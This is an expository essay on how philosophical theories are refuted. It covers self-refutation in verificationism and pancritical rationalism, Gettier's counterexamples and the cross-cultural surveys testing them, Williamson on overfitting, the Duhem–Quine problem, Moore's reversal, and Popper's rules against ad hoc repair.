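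*Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents* (Uebel 2019) shows that Ayer was wrong when he later said that the Circle had tended to ignore this difficulty. Otto Neurath, a member of the Circle, often complained in its meetings that Wittgenstein's remarks about meaning broke his own rules. In 1934 Rudolf Carnap raised the objection himself, imagining a critic who tells the positivists that they "cut off the branch" they sit on.

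Carnap's answer was that a philosophical thesis can be an assertion or a proposal. If a town council says that cars on the High Street travel at under twenty miles an hour, its assertion is true or false. If it proposes a limit of twenty miles an hour, people judge the proposal by whether it would make the street better. Carnap offered his version of the principle, that every non-analytic sentence must be open to confirmation, as a proposal for building the language of science, to be judged by how simple and useful the resulting language is. A proposal is neither true nor false, so it can't be false if true. Uebel thinks this disposes of the self-refutation objection, at least for Carnap, and Melogno (2014), in *Verificationism and Self-Refutation*, also finds replies among the logical empiricists consistent enough to resist it.

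The drawback of this escape is clearest in Ayer's second edition of 1946. Ayer now called the principle a definition, though "not supposed to be entirely arbitrary", and allowed that anybody could adopt a different definition of "meaning". He thought it unlikely that any metaphysician would give in, and wrote that eliminating metaphysics would also require detailed analyses of particular metaphysical arguments.

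That is a large concession, because in 1936 Ayer could dismiss Bradley's sentence without asking what Bradley was trying to explain. Ten years later he had to take arguments one at a time, like everyone else. Uebel considers Ayer's definition weaker than Carnap's proposal because Ayer tied it to how people ordinarily understand statements, which critics could dispute. Bradley could reject either one. He would presumably have agreed with Carnap that his sentence had no place in a language designed for science.

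Justus's *Verificationism* separates the principle's self-refutation from a second problem, the difficulty of stating it so that it lets in science and keeps out nonsense. The strictest version, which demanded conclusive verification, ruled out "Arsenic is poisonous", because no finite number of poisonings covers every case. Ayer's first looser version counted a statement as verifiable if, together with other premises, it entailed an observation that those premises did not entail alone. He soon admitted that this let in every statement. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "This is white", which neither entails alone. Ayer tightened the rule in 1946, but Alonzo Church showed in 1949 that the new version failed too.

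Justus argues that Ayer's and Carnap's criteria can both be amended, and Leitgeb (2024), in *Vindicating the verifiability criterion*, defends a more modest criterion on which a sentence is meaningful only relative to a language. Proposals like these could help with the problem of wording. They would not restore Ayer's shortcut unless metaphysicians also had to accept the criterion. (*How much philosophy has been eliminated* discusses philosophers' agreement that positivism failed.)

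Hilary Putnam thought the objection applied to much more than positivism. Suppose someone holds that a claim is rationally acceptable only if it passes some set of publicly agreed tests. That view is itself a philosophical claim, and Putnam argued that the agreed tests could never establish it, so by its own standard it isn't rationally acceptable. Carnap's reply is available here too, since a community can adopt its tests as a policy, but it can't then claim that the policy proves outsiders irrational.

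### Is everything open to criticism?

Popper found the same kind of problem in one form of rationalism. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he described an "uncritical" rationalist, who accepts nothing that argument or experience can't support. This rationalist can't support his own attitude that way, because argument and experience persuade only people who are already willing to consider them. By his own rule, he must therefore discard the rule. Popper called this inconsistent, but strictly it is closer to Clifford's problem, because the rule hasn't turned out to be false, but nobody can follow it and keep it.

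Popper concluded that everyone who adopts a rational attitude does so without an argument, out of what he called an "irrational faith in reason". He recommended this faith on moral grounds, because he was convinced that people who put emotion and passion above reason end up settling disputes by force.

Bartley thought that Popper had given his opponents a defence, because a believer could now answer any complaint about faith with "you too". Philosophers call this reply the tu quoque. Agassi (2012) recalls in *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified* that Bartley even called Popper a fideist, someone who rests everything on faith, and that this greatly annoyed Popper.

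Popper had called the rationalist's starting point irrational only because it lacked support. Yet on his account scientists have no support for their conjectures either, and are rational because they test them. Bartley applied the same standard to rationalism. His rationalist needs no faith, because he holds every position open to criticism, including rationalism itself, and would drop any of them if the criticism were good enough. The problems with this view, called pancritical rationalism, begin with his willingness to drop rationalism itself.

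J. F. Post argued in 1972 that the view generates a paradox. Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, quotes the derivation in Bartley's own words. It concerns two statements:

> A. All positions are open to criticism.
> B. A is open to criticism.

The derivation runs as follows, with "open to criticism" meaning that somebody could show the position to be false:

1. A entails B, because A is itself a position.
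2. Suppose somebody shows that B is false. Then she has also shown that A is false, by modus tollens.
3. If she has shown that A is false, then A was open to criticism.
4. But that is what B says, so B is true.
5. So nobody can show that B is false, because anyone who did would also show that it is true. B is not open to criticism.
6. A says that all positions are open to criticism, and B isn't. So A is false.

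In the second edition of *The Retreat to Commitment*, Bartley replied that this is what Post, following W. V. Quine, calls a "veridical paradox", an argument that looks absurd but has a true conclusion. It is not an antinomy like the liar sentence, where a contradiction follows whether we assume the sentence is true or false. No contradiction remains if A is false and B is true but beyond criticism, though this does not help somebody who believes A. Bartley also said that his theory was about people, not statements. A person is rational because of how he holds and has examined his views, and no statement is rational or irrational in itself.

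David Miller replied in his book *Critical Rationalism* (1994) that a rationalist can hold a position open to criticism even if some of its consequences are not. Newton's theory, like every theory, entails that it will rain or not rain tomorrow. No observation could contradict that, and nobody thinks it makes Newton's theory less testable. Bartley had made the same point when he denied that conclusions inherit the testability of their premises. On this view, B can be an uncriticizable consequence of A, and the rationalist is still open to criticism of A.

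This works if B is only a consequence. But Bartley's rationalist uses B to answer believers who accuse him of having a dogma of his own. It is hard to see why B shouldn't then count as one of his positions, and if it does, A as stated is false.

A better reply distinguishes two meanings of "open to criticism". The philosopher Taliga, whose 2022 paper Cíntora discusses, points out that the derivation needs the strong meaning, "somebody could show it to be false". But nobody can show that a true statement is false, so on this meaning "2 + 2 = 4" already refutes A, and Post's argument is unnecessary. On the weaker meaning, "somebody could argue that it is false", there is no paradox, because people can argue against B and fail, and their failure doesn't show whether A is false. But people can argue badly against anything, so on this meaning A is true but almost empty.

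Taliga's intermediate proposal is that a position is open to criticism if we can draw consequences from it and see whether they conflict with values we prefer. Cíntora grants that this removes the paradox but thinks it is too permissive. He imagines a creationist who reads Genesis literally, listens to the geologists, and meets each objection with another ad hoc repair. When a critic complains, the creationist answers that avoiding ad hoc repairs isn't one of his values. He has still held his belief open to criticism in Taliga's sense, so he counts as rational.

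Cíntora also argues that nobody can criticise the value of argument without relying on arguments, so the value of argument looks like a dogma after all. Bartley himself called it an "absolute presupposition" of critical argument. But relying on something to criticise it needn't be circular in a bad way. Russell, for example, assumed Frege's axioms to refute them. If careful argument kept leading people to conclude that careful argument is unreliable, they would have found a serious problem with it by arguing. They would still need some logic to recognise the problem, and Cíntora is right that nobody can do without logic altogether.

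Pancritical rationalism survives as a policy of never protecting a view by refusing to hear objections. A rationalist can follow this policy whether or not some odd sentence such as B is beyond refutation, because any protection B has would come from logic and not from him. This answers the tu quoque, which depended on the claim that everyone *must* shield something by faith. Like Carnap's proposal, the policy gives no proof that people who reject it are mistaken. The creationist doesn't refute the policy, but he shows that besides listening to criticism, we need ways to tell when a criticism has succeeded. Imre Lakatos complained that calling every position criticizable is pointless without saying what the criticism would be, and Bartley's four checks partly answer him.

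### When a theory can exempt itself

People who learn that "Every rule has exceptions" refutes itself will usually say they meant every *other* rule. Defenders of philosophical theories often exempt their own theories in the same way. The exemption is ad hoc if the reasons for the theory also apply to the theory itself.

Popper's own criterion passes this test. No observation could contradict the statement that empirical theories are the falsifiable ones, so the criterion isn't falsifiable. But Popper offered it as a convention for marking off empirical science, not for dismissing everything else, so it doesn't need to be falsifiable. Carnap's requirement of confirmability has a similar defense, since he imposed it because scientists make claims about the world, and the requirement itself is a rule for constructing a language, not a claim of that kind.

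Protagoras based his case for relativism on two people who disagree about whether the wind is cold, neither of whom he thought was mistaken. But people disagree about relativism too. If he says that Socrates is simply mistaken about it, he needs to explain why neither person could be simply mistaken about the wind. He could limit relativism to qualities such as warmth and taste. That view is reasonable, and Socrates's argument doesn't refute it, but it is no longer a theory of truth.

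Some self-refuting views can't be saved by restating them. "There are no truths" can't become "There are no truths except this one" without losing the reason anyone had for saying it. For other views, the test is whether the restated version still does the original's job. The verification principle was supposed to eliminate metaphysics, and the version that avoids refuting itself can't do that, though it may still be a good rule for scientists. Bartley wanted to show that a rationalist needs no leap of faith, and restating his view as a policy is enough to show that.

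## Refutation by imagined counterexample

Even if a theory is consistent and passes its own test, critics can sometimes refute it with a counterexample, a single real or imagined case in which a general claim is false.

Whether an imaginary case can refute a claim depends on what the claim is about. Suppose a commuter believes that the number 12 bus leaves at 8:05 every weekday. That is a claim about what happens, so she can't refute it by imagining a morning when the bus is late. But suppose a friend tells her that being the number 12 just *is* being the bus that leaves at 8:05. If he were right, a number 12 that left at 8:10 would be as impossible as a four-sided triangle. But she can imagine the bus getting a flat tyre and leaving five minutes late with "12" still on the front. Since this could happen, the friend is wrong, even if the bus has never been late.

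Philosophers who ask what knowledge is, or what makes an action free, usually want conditions that hold in every possible case of knowledge or free action and in no other case. They call such an account an analysis. To refute an analysis of knowledge, a critic needs only one possible case that meets the conditions but isn't knowledge, or one possible case of knowledge that doesn't meet them.

### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

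The most famous refutation of this kind is Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier argued against the view that you know something if and only if it is true, you believe it, and you are justified in believing it. He found versions of this view in Ayer and in the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The view is attractive because it separates knowledge from luck. Someone who correctly guesses the winner of a horse race has a true belief but no justification for it, and we would not say that she knew.

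Gettier made two assumptions about justification. The first is that you can be justified in believing something false, for example if you trust a normally reliable timetable that contains a misprint. The second is that if you are justified in believing one thing and correctly deduce another from it, you are justified in believing that too.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them.

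Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he is justified in believing it because he deduced it from something he had strong evidence for. But Gettier thought that Smith clearly doesn't know it. The coins in Smith's pocket make it true, but he based his belief on the coins in Jones's.

Gettier's other case uses the rule that lets you infer "p or q" from p, which is also behind line 3 of Popper's proof about Caesar. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has always owned one and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. It turns out that Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car, while Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Again Smith has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to have knowledge.

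### The steps of the argument

Written out, the refutation looks like this:

1. Necessarily, anyone who has a justified true belief has knowledge. (Part of the analysis.)
2. Somebody could be in Smith's position. (The possible case.)
3. Anybody in Smith's position would have a justified true belief without knowledge. (The judgement about the case.)
4. So somebody could have a justified true belief without knowledge. (From 2 and 3.)

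Line 4 contradicts line 1, so anyone who accepts lines 2 and 3 must reject the analysis, by the same reasoning that made the commuter give up her belief about the bus. Hardly anyone disputes line 2, because company presidents do mislead people and men do carry coins.

Line 3 is harder to state correctly than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* describes a difficulty that Williamson raised in 2007. Gettier's story doesn't rule out that a reliable friend watched every applicant empty his pockets and told Smith that each of them had ten coins. In that case, Smith would know that the successful man had ten coins, so line 3 is false if it covers everyone who fits the story.

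Williamson's solution was to read line 3 as an ordinary "if" statement: if somebody were in the position Gettier describes, he would have a justified true belief without knowledge. We ignore odd possibilities when we make such statements, so "If you dropped that glass, it would break" can be true even though somebody might catch it. But if a real man fits Gettier's story and also has a well-informed friend, Williamson's statement is false, and it seems strange that the refutation of a theory of knowledge should depend on whether such a man exists.

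Anna-Sara Malmgren's version avoids this. She takes the judgement to be that somebody *could* fit the story and have a justified true belief without knowledge. Line 4 follows directly, and people who fit the story in odd ways make no difference. Some philosophers worry that this comes too close to just denying the analysis. But few people found the analysis obvious in itself. Most accepted it because it agreed with their judgements about cases, so a case where it doesn't agree is a fair objection.

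### Repairs and the barns

Smith infers his conclusions from two false premises, "Jones will get the job" and "Jones owns a Ford". So philosophers tried adding a fourth condition for knowledge, that the belief must not rest on a false premise. Smith's beliefs fail this condition in both stories, so they don't count as knowledge, as intended.

In 1976 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman published a case, which he credited to Carl Ginet, that challenges the idea that a justified true belief is knowledge as long as it isn't inferred from a false premise. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn, and correctly believes that it is a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and that he happens to be looking at the only real one. His belief comes from looking at the barn, so he hasn't inferred it from a false premise.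 Many philosophers still deny that he knows it is a barn, because he would have mistaken any of the façades for one.

If Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn, the repaired analysis is too weak, because it counts his belief as knowledge. But John Turri remarks in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* that intuitions about Henry are divided. The barn case is therefore weaker evidence against the repaired analysis than the coin case is against the original. A philosopher who thinks Henry does know, because he looked straight at a barn in good light, can keep the fourth condition.

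The condition also seems too strong in some cases. In an example from Ted Warfield, a speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people in the room and concludes that he has enough. He has miscounted, and there are 52. His premise is false, but surely he knows that he has enough handouts.

Dozens of proposals followed, and critics found counterexamples to them too. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why this kept happening. If a proposal adds a condition that a false belief could still meet, a critic can describe a belief that meets it but is false through bad luck, then add good luck that makes the belief true. Smith's bad luck is that the president misleads him about the job, and his good luck is that he has ten coins himself. The only sure way to prevent such counterexamples is to adopt a condition that no false belief could meet, and then we would know very little. John Norton draws a similar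 lesson in *Epistemic Fallibilism*, treating the enormous literature on such cases as a failure to accept that justification is fallible.

### What takes the place of observation

The commuter found out that the bus hadn't left by standing at the stop and looking, but Smith is imaginary, so nobody can look at him. Philosophers rely instead on the judgement that he doesn't know, which they often call an intuition. George Bealer holds that an intuition is a matter of how things seem, which can differ from what we believe. Frege's Basic Law V still seems true to people who know that Russell derived a contradiction from it, much as a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Most of us have no intuition about whether 643 × 721 is 463,603, even though we can work out that it is.

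Williamson has defended relying on such judgements by pointing out that they come from an ability we use every day. Someone who says "If I had missed the 8:05, I would have been late" is judging a case that never happened, and she often knows she is right. *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson 2023) compares this ability to observation. Both can give us knowledge, and both sometimes go wrong. Philosophers also have something like a rule of repeatability, in that one person's verdict on a story usually refutes nothing until other philosophers consider the story themselves and reach the same verdict.

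Mizrahi (2015), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues that this isn't enough for a refutation. He compares Gettier's argument with an old objection to Copernicus. If the earth moves around the sun, the stars should appear to shift, and nobody could see any shift. But the objectors had assumed that the stars were close enough for people to see the shift without a telescope, and they are much too far away. The missing shift showed only that either Copernicus's theory or that assumption was false. Likewise, Mizrahi says, Gettier's argument assumes that judging imaginary cases is a good way to find out about knowledge, so it shows only that either the analysis or this assumption is false.

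The parallel isn't exact. Copernicus's theory implied a visible shift only when combined with the assumption about distance, whereas the analysis needs no assumption about our powers of judgement to imply that Smith knows. That assumption comes in later, as a reason to believe that Smith *doesn't* know. Gettier's argument is therefore valid as it stands. But Mizrahi is right that nobody should trust its conclusion more than they trust the judgement in line 3.

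He also thinks that philosophers who rely on such judgements must show that the judgements are reliable, as Galileo had to show that his telescope was before anyone could use it against Ptolemy's astronomy. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, describes a difficulty with this that Robert Cummins raised. Galileo's contemporaries could look at a distant mountain through the telescope, then walk there and compare. We have no similar way to check our judgements about the nature of knowledge. Ernest Sosa replied to Cummins that we can't check perception as a whole either. This is true, but we can check sight against touch, and it is hard to see what we could check intuitions against in the same way.

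Critics can, however, check whether other people make the same judgement.

### Asking other people

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students in the United States a short story like Gettier's. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that thieves have stolen the Buick and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Most students with a Western background said that he only believes it, compared with 43% of those with an East Asian background and 39% of those with a South Asian background.

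This result alarmed many people, because it suggested that Gettier had refuted an account of what Western philosophers *call* knowledge. But each Asian group had only 23 members, and the researchers asked all the questions in English. Other researchers got conflicting results. When Turri presented one of the same stories in stages to 27 Indians online, 85% gave Gettier's verdict.

Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, tried to settle the matter by questioning 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. Stich had also co-written the 2001 study. In one story, Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home. He rings a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, so he believes his wife is in hospital. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital, so his belief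 is true.

The researchers included three other stories: a second one of the same type, an ordinary case of knowledge in which a man looks at a red table in good light, and a case of justified false belief. They asked about knowledge in two ways, because people sometimes say someone "knew" a thing when they mean only that he felt sure of it. The first question was whether the person knew, and the second asked participants to choose between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know". The researchers then excluded everyone who had found the belief unjustified in any of the four stories, since these people weren't judging a justified true belief. This left 245 people, less than half the sample.

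On the question with the contrast, between 65% and 95% of participants denied knowledge in the stories modelled on Gettier's, depending on the country and story. The wording alone can't explain this, because far fewer denied knowledge in the case of the red table. On the plain question, though, only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied knowledge. Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali verb *jáná* doesn't always separate knowing from believing. That seems plausible, but they would have to test this conjecture separately.

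Their next study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, presented the hospital story to 2,838 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages, and analyzed answers from 2,230 of them. Answers to the plain question differed from place to place, but not between East and West. British, Chinese and South Korean participants all had odds of denying knowledge between 3.5 and 4 times those of French participants, after adjustment for age, gender and personality. Men and women did not differ. People who answered all three trick questions correctly on a test of reflective thinking had about twice the odds of denying knowledge as people who got none right.

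A still larger project, *Registered Replication Report* (2024), questioned 4,724 people in 19 regions about three stories. It followed up an experiment in which Turri and others had found that people attributed knowledge about equally in cases of ordinary justified true belief and in cases where the belief was about a genuine object among counterfeits, which are rather like Henry's barn. This time, participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, compared cases in which the evidence is genuine with cases in which it only appears to be. In three experiments, people were generally less willing to attribute knowledge when the evidence was only apparent, but some results differed between the two countries, so culture may still affect the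 details.

These surveys have largely overturned the 2001 result. Philosophers' verdict on cases like Smith's is common in many countries, though far from unanimous, and Mizrahi's suggestion that it is probably idiosyncratic now looks wrong for the central cases. Checking this required experiments, with samples, control stories and translators. No observation could contradict the analysis of knowledge by itself, but the claim that most people would deny that Smith knows is falsifiable in Popper's sense. Anyone who defends line 3 by appealing to what everybody thinks has made an empirical claim.

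### Judgements that everyone shares and that are wrong

However, people can agree about a case and still be wrong. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson argues that humans share some heuristics, or quick rules of thumb, for judging cases, and that these work well enough to be useful but lead everyone to make the same mistakes.

*Heuristics* (Williamson 2023) gives the example of the rule that small changes don't matter. If you learn today who the president of Tajikistan is and somebody asks you tomorrow, you will give the same name without checking. Nobody could get through a day without this rule, but it can lead to a contradiction. A man with a full head of hair isn't bald, and pulling out one hair doesn't make a man bald if he wasn't already. So he still isn't bald after losing one hair, or two, and so on until he has none. Each judgement along the way seems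 obviously right, but together they contradict the obvious fact that a man with no hair is bald. At least one of the judgements must be false, and a survey wouldn't help to find it, because nearly everybody would make the same mistake.

A true theory may clash with a judgement that everyone shares. Philosophers who drop a theory at the first such clash are liable to discard true theories and never return to them. A theory must also fit many judgements. Suppose theorists of knowledge have collected sixty verdicts on imaginary cases, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all sixty are right is under 5%.

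Williamson thinks that trying to fit every verdict anyway leads to what scientists call overfitting. Suppose a candle burns down by 2 cm an hour from a height of 20 cm, and somebody measures it every hour:

| Hours | True height | Measured height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 1 | 18 cm | 18 cm |
| 2 | 16 cm | 17 cm (misread) |
| 3 | 14 cm | 14 cm |

A cubic curve passes exactly through all four measurements and predicts that the candle will be 6 cm high after four hours. The straight line closest to the measurements misses each of them slightly, but it predicts 12.5 cm, and the true answer is 12. The line misses the third measurement by the most, which is a hint that something went wrong there. The curve gives no such hint, because it passes through the mistaken measurement as exactly as it does the others.

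Williamson argues that analyses of knowledge were overfitted, like a curve adjusted to pass through every data point. Philosophers added an "and" when an analysis let in too much and an "or" when it let in too little, and then new cases refuted the longer version. He compares this to the astronomers who added another circle to Ptolemy's system whenever a planet was in the wrong place. The longer analyses are also hard to believe as accounts of an everyday concept, because small children use the word "know" fluently, while trained philosophers need time and care to work out whether one of these analyses applies to a new story.

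This doesn't mean that adding complexity is always a mistake. Williamson himself praises the addition of possible worlds to the study of logic around 1960, which was a complication but soon proved useful in linguistics and computer science. (*Choosing which assumption to give up* discusses how to tell a good repair from a bad one.)

Blaming heuristics could become too easy a way to save a favourite theory. Greco (2025), reviewing *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter", who holds, for example, that a single hair marks the boundary between being bald and not. Many people would rather adopt a more complicated logic than believe this. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a reply to Kit Fine's 2026 comments, Williamson says he isn't recommending general doubt about our judgements. Vision also relies on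 unconscious rules of thumb, and we still learn a great deal by looking. He wants philosophers to weed out bad data as scientists do, which requires finding the particular heuristic at fault.

### Could the old analysis be right after all?

Twenty years earlier, Weatherson had suggested that a good enough theory might justify rejecting the judgement that Smith lacks knowledge. He thought it possible, though perhaps not likely, that knowledge is justified true belief and that nearly everyone misjudges Gettier's stories.

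Some of our judgements about knowledge have to be wrong, since all of these seem true to many people:

- What you know depends only on your evidence, so two people with the same evidence know the same things.
- We know many things about the world around us.
- Some possible victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do and are wrong about nearly everything around them.
- Whatever anyone knows is true.

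The first three imply that the victims know many things that are false, which contradicts the last. No theory of knowledge can fit all four, so every theorist has to reject at least one.

Weatherson proposes to judge a theory on balance. Counterexamples count against it, especially when the judgement behind them is strong and nobody can explain it away. But the theory should also be simple, pick out a category that matters, and have no unacceptable general consequences. People once classified whales as fish because they live in the sea. We gave up that judgement when we adopted a better classification, and we now say that those people were wrong, not that they meant something different by "fish". Philosophers already treat ethics this way. Utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness. They know that most people judge it wrong to punish an innocent man even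 when doing so would produce the most happiness, but they don't consider their theory refuted.

Weatherson accepts that the approach has limits, since a theory can reform our judgements but can't discard most of them. The theory "You know something if and only if you exist and it is true" is very simple, but it is hopeless because it gets almost every case wrong.

McGinn offers a different defence in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, arguing that a good theory of what knowledge is doesn't have to hold in every conceivable case. Similarly, the commuter's friend could say that leaving at 8:05 tells you most of what matters about the number 12, and an imaginary breakdown wouldn't refute that. But this defence doesn't answer Gettier's question, which was whether justified true belief is *sufficient* for knowledge.

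Williamson agrees with Weatherson that a heuristic could in principle have misled us about Smith. But he asks anyone who says that one did to name the heuristic, give independent evidence that we use it, and show that it produces the verdict on Gettier's cases. He also asks them to explain why "know" would still refer to justified true belief when we don't use it that way. He knows of no promising attempt to do all this.

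He also argues that the old analysis is a bad theory for reasons that don't depend on our judgment about Smith's case. We say that a dog knows where its bowl is, but it would be odd to ask whether the dog is justified. And the category of justified true belief is less natural than it sounds. Smith has a justified but false belief that Jones owns a Ford. Suppose he idly infers that Jones owns a Ford or the oak had 41,207 leaves at noon yesterday, and the oak did have that many. His evidence about the Ford makes the belief justified, and the leaves make it true. According to the analysis he knows it, although the part he has evidence for is false and he has no idea about the part that is true. The same inference would work with any other truth he has never heard of.

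Williamson shows that, in simple formal models, the justified-true-belief analysis counts a person as knowing exactly the statements of the form "p or q" where p is true and the person justifiably believes q. The models assume that anyone who justifiably believes q also justifiably believes every statement of the form "q or r", which isn't true of real people. Even so, the result undermines Weatherson's best argument for the analysis, which was that it picks out a simple and significant category. Weatherson ends his paper with a related objection from Peter Klein. There seem to be two unrelated ways of having a justified true belief, one in which the justification is connected with the truth and one in which they coincide by luck, so grouping them may not give a natural category. Weatherson found this objection at least initially compelling, and thought it a better use of Gettier's cases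 than simply asserting that Smith doesn't know.

David Lewis thought Gettier might be one of the very few people to have conclusively refuted a philosophical theory (*How much philosophy has been eliminated* returns to this). The case against the analysis is strong, and it no longer rests only on Gettier's three-page paper. The judgment that Smith lacks knowledge has held up fairly well when researchers tested it abroad, and nobody has found a heuristic that would explain it away. The analysis also looks artificial to a critic who doesn't rely on Smith's case.

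## Choosing which assumption to give up

Gettier's argument shows that the old analysis of knowledge and the judgement about Smith can't both be right. Most philosophers dropped the analysis. Weatherson considered dropping the judgement instead, and he made no mistake in logic. Every refutation by argument leaves this choice open, because it proves that certain statements can't all be true without showing which of them is false.

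### The Duhem–Quine problem

The commuter who waited in vain for the number 12 learned only that she was wrong about the bus or about the day. Her watch might also have been slow. Let T be the theory she is testing, and let A₁ to Aₙ be the other assumptions behind her prediction P. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", her reasoning is:

> (T ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → P
>
> ¬P
>
> Therefore, ¬T ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ

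To get from the last line to ¬T, she would have to know that every one of the A's is true.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, illustrated the difficulty with light. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny, fast particles, and his theory implied that they travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. Many physicists concluded that light doesn't consist of particles. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted the particles only in combination with Newton's assumptions about the forces acting on them. He thought that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit the measurement if they had cared to. (Einstein brought back particles of light in 1905, in a very different theory.)

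Duhem thought that a physicist with a faulty theory was like a doctor, who has to guess the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole patient. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one. According to the philosopher Milena Ivanova, Duhem held that no rule could determine whether to drop the theory or something else, and that scientists ultimately rely on intuition.

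Duhem was writing about physics and thought testing was simpler in a subject like physiology. W. V. Quine later extended the point to all our beliefs about the world, and even to logic. Philosophers named the problem after both men, although their arguments differ a good deal.

Popper admitted that when we can test only a large part of a theory at once, it is "sheer guesswork" which ingredient to blame. But he thought this should trouble only people who wanted certainty, since the theory was a guess to begin with. He also thought we can often do better than guess blindly. For example, an observed counterexample might satisfy all the axioms of a physical theory except one, which would then be the one to blame, much as Benzmüller's two-world model pointed to Gödel's third axiom.

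This second reply is weaker than it looks because a physicist, unlike the inventor of a model, doesn't decide what is true in the world she studies. She can't know that her counterexample satisfies the other axioms unless she already knows that they hold in the actual world, and Duhem doubted that she could know this.

Popper's better argument was that physicists can trace their failures because some of their theories succeed for a while. If every theory failed its first test, nobody would have any idea where the fault lay. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that they knew all the planets. They worked out where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune there. When Mercury strayed too, they tried the same repair and named the missing planet Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory later explained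 Mercury's orbit without it. Astronomers used the same logic in both cases, and observation settled which assumption to blame.

Philosophers rarely get this kind of help. Nobody can check Gettier's two assumptions about justification by pointing a telescope at them.

### Moore's reversal

Hume's principles about knowledge imply that nobody knows of anything outside his own mind. In lectures that he gave in 1910–11, the English philosopher G. E. Moore tried this on a pencil. Hume's argument, applied to the pencil, is:

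> If Hume's principles are true, I don't know that this pencil exists.
>
> Hume's principles are true.
>
> Therefore, I don't know that this pencil exists.

Moore kept the opening line and turned the rest round:

> If Hume's principles are true, I don't know that this pencil exists.
>
> I do know that this pencil exists.
>
> Therefore, Hume's principles are not all true.

Both arguments are valid. Anyone who accepts the premise they share has to give up either Hume's principles or the claim to know that the pencil exists, and Moore was much surer of the second.

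Suppose you are 99% sure that you know the pencil exists, and that two principles together imply that you don't. Then you can be at most 1% sure that both principles are true, so your confidence in at least one of them can't be above 50.5%. But if the argument used ten principles, you could be 90% sure of each and still reject the conclusion. The more premises an argument has, the less you learn about any one of them by rejecting the conclusion.

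One worry about Moore's method is that it lets people keep any belief they hold firmly enough. In 1600, a man could have said he was surer that the earth stood still than of any astronomer's premises. He would have been wrong, and Galileo later explained why the mistake was so natural. Everything in the cabin of a smoothly moving ship behaves as it would in harbour, and likewise we would feel at rest whether or not the earth moved.

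An idealist can try to explain our certainty about the pencil in the same way, since a dreamer might feel just as sure of it. But astronomers also had independent reasons to think that the earth moved, whereas Hume's principles were the only reason he gave for doubting the pencil. Moore's reversal is reasonable, then, when nobody has both a good case against the firm belief and an explanation of why we would hold it even if it were false. It still requires judging which belief is safer, and careful people can disagree about that.

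### Popper's rules against ad hoc repair

Popper knew that a determined defender can always protect a theory by blaming something else. In *Falsifiability* he listed four ways of doing this and gave a rule for each:

| Way of saving the theory | Popper's rule |
|---|---|
| Add a further hypothesis | Accept it only if it makes the whole system more testable |
| Change the meaning of a term | Treat the result as a new theory and examine it afresh |
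| Doubt the experimenter | Accept a repeatable experiment, or answer it with another experiment |
| Doubt the theorist, who may yet derive the awkward result from the theory | Ignore derivations that nobody has produced |

Popper's example of a bad addition was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that objects shrink in the direction of their motion. They were trying to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed in the 1880s to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. The shrinking would be just enough to hide the effect. Popper said that this suggestion had no testable consequences of its own, but he later accepted Grünbaum's objection that it had some, though fewer than Einstein's theory of relativity. His example of a good addition was Wolfgang Pauli's principle that no two electrons in an atom can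 be in the same state, which rules out many things that atomic theory had allowed.

Requiring new predictions isn't enough, because anyone can add one to a theory. Someone could save astrology from a failed horoscope by introducing a new hypothesis and predicting a lake of mercury on some distant moon. The revised theory would be testable in a new way. So Popper also required that a good theory pass some of its new tests.

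These rules are much harder to apply in philosophy, because a repaired theory usually makes no new predictions. The dozens of amended analyses of knowledge are all compatible with every possible observation, so none of them is more testable than the one before it. Popper's rule about meanings still applies in full, so a philosopher who quietly starts using "know" in a new sense hasn't answered Gettier.

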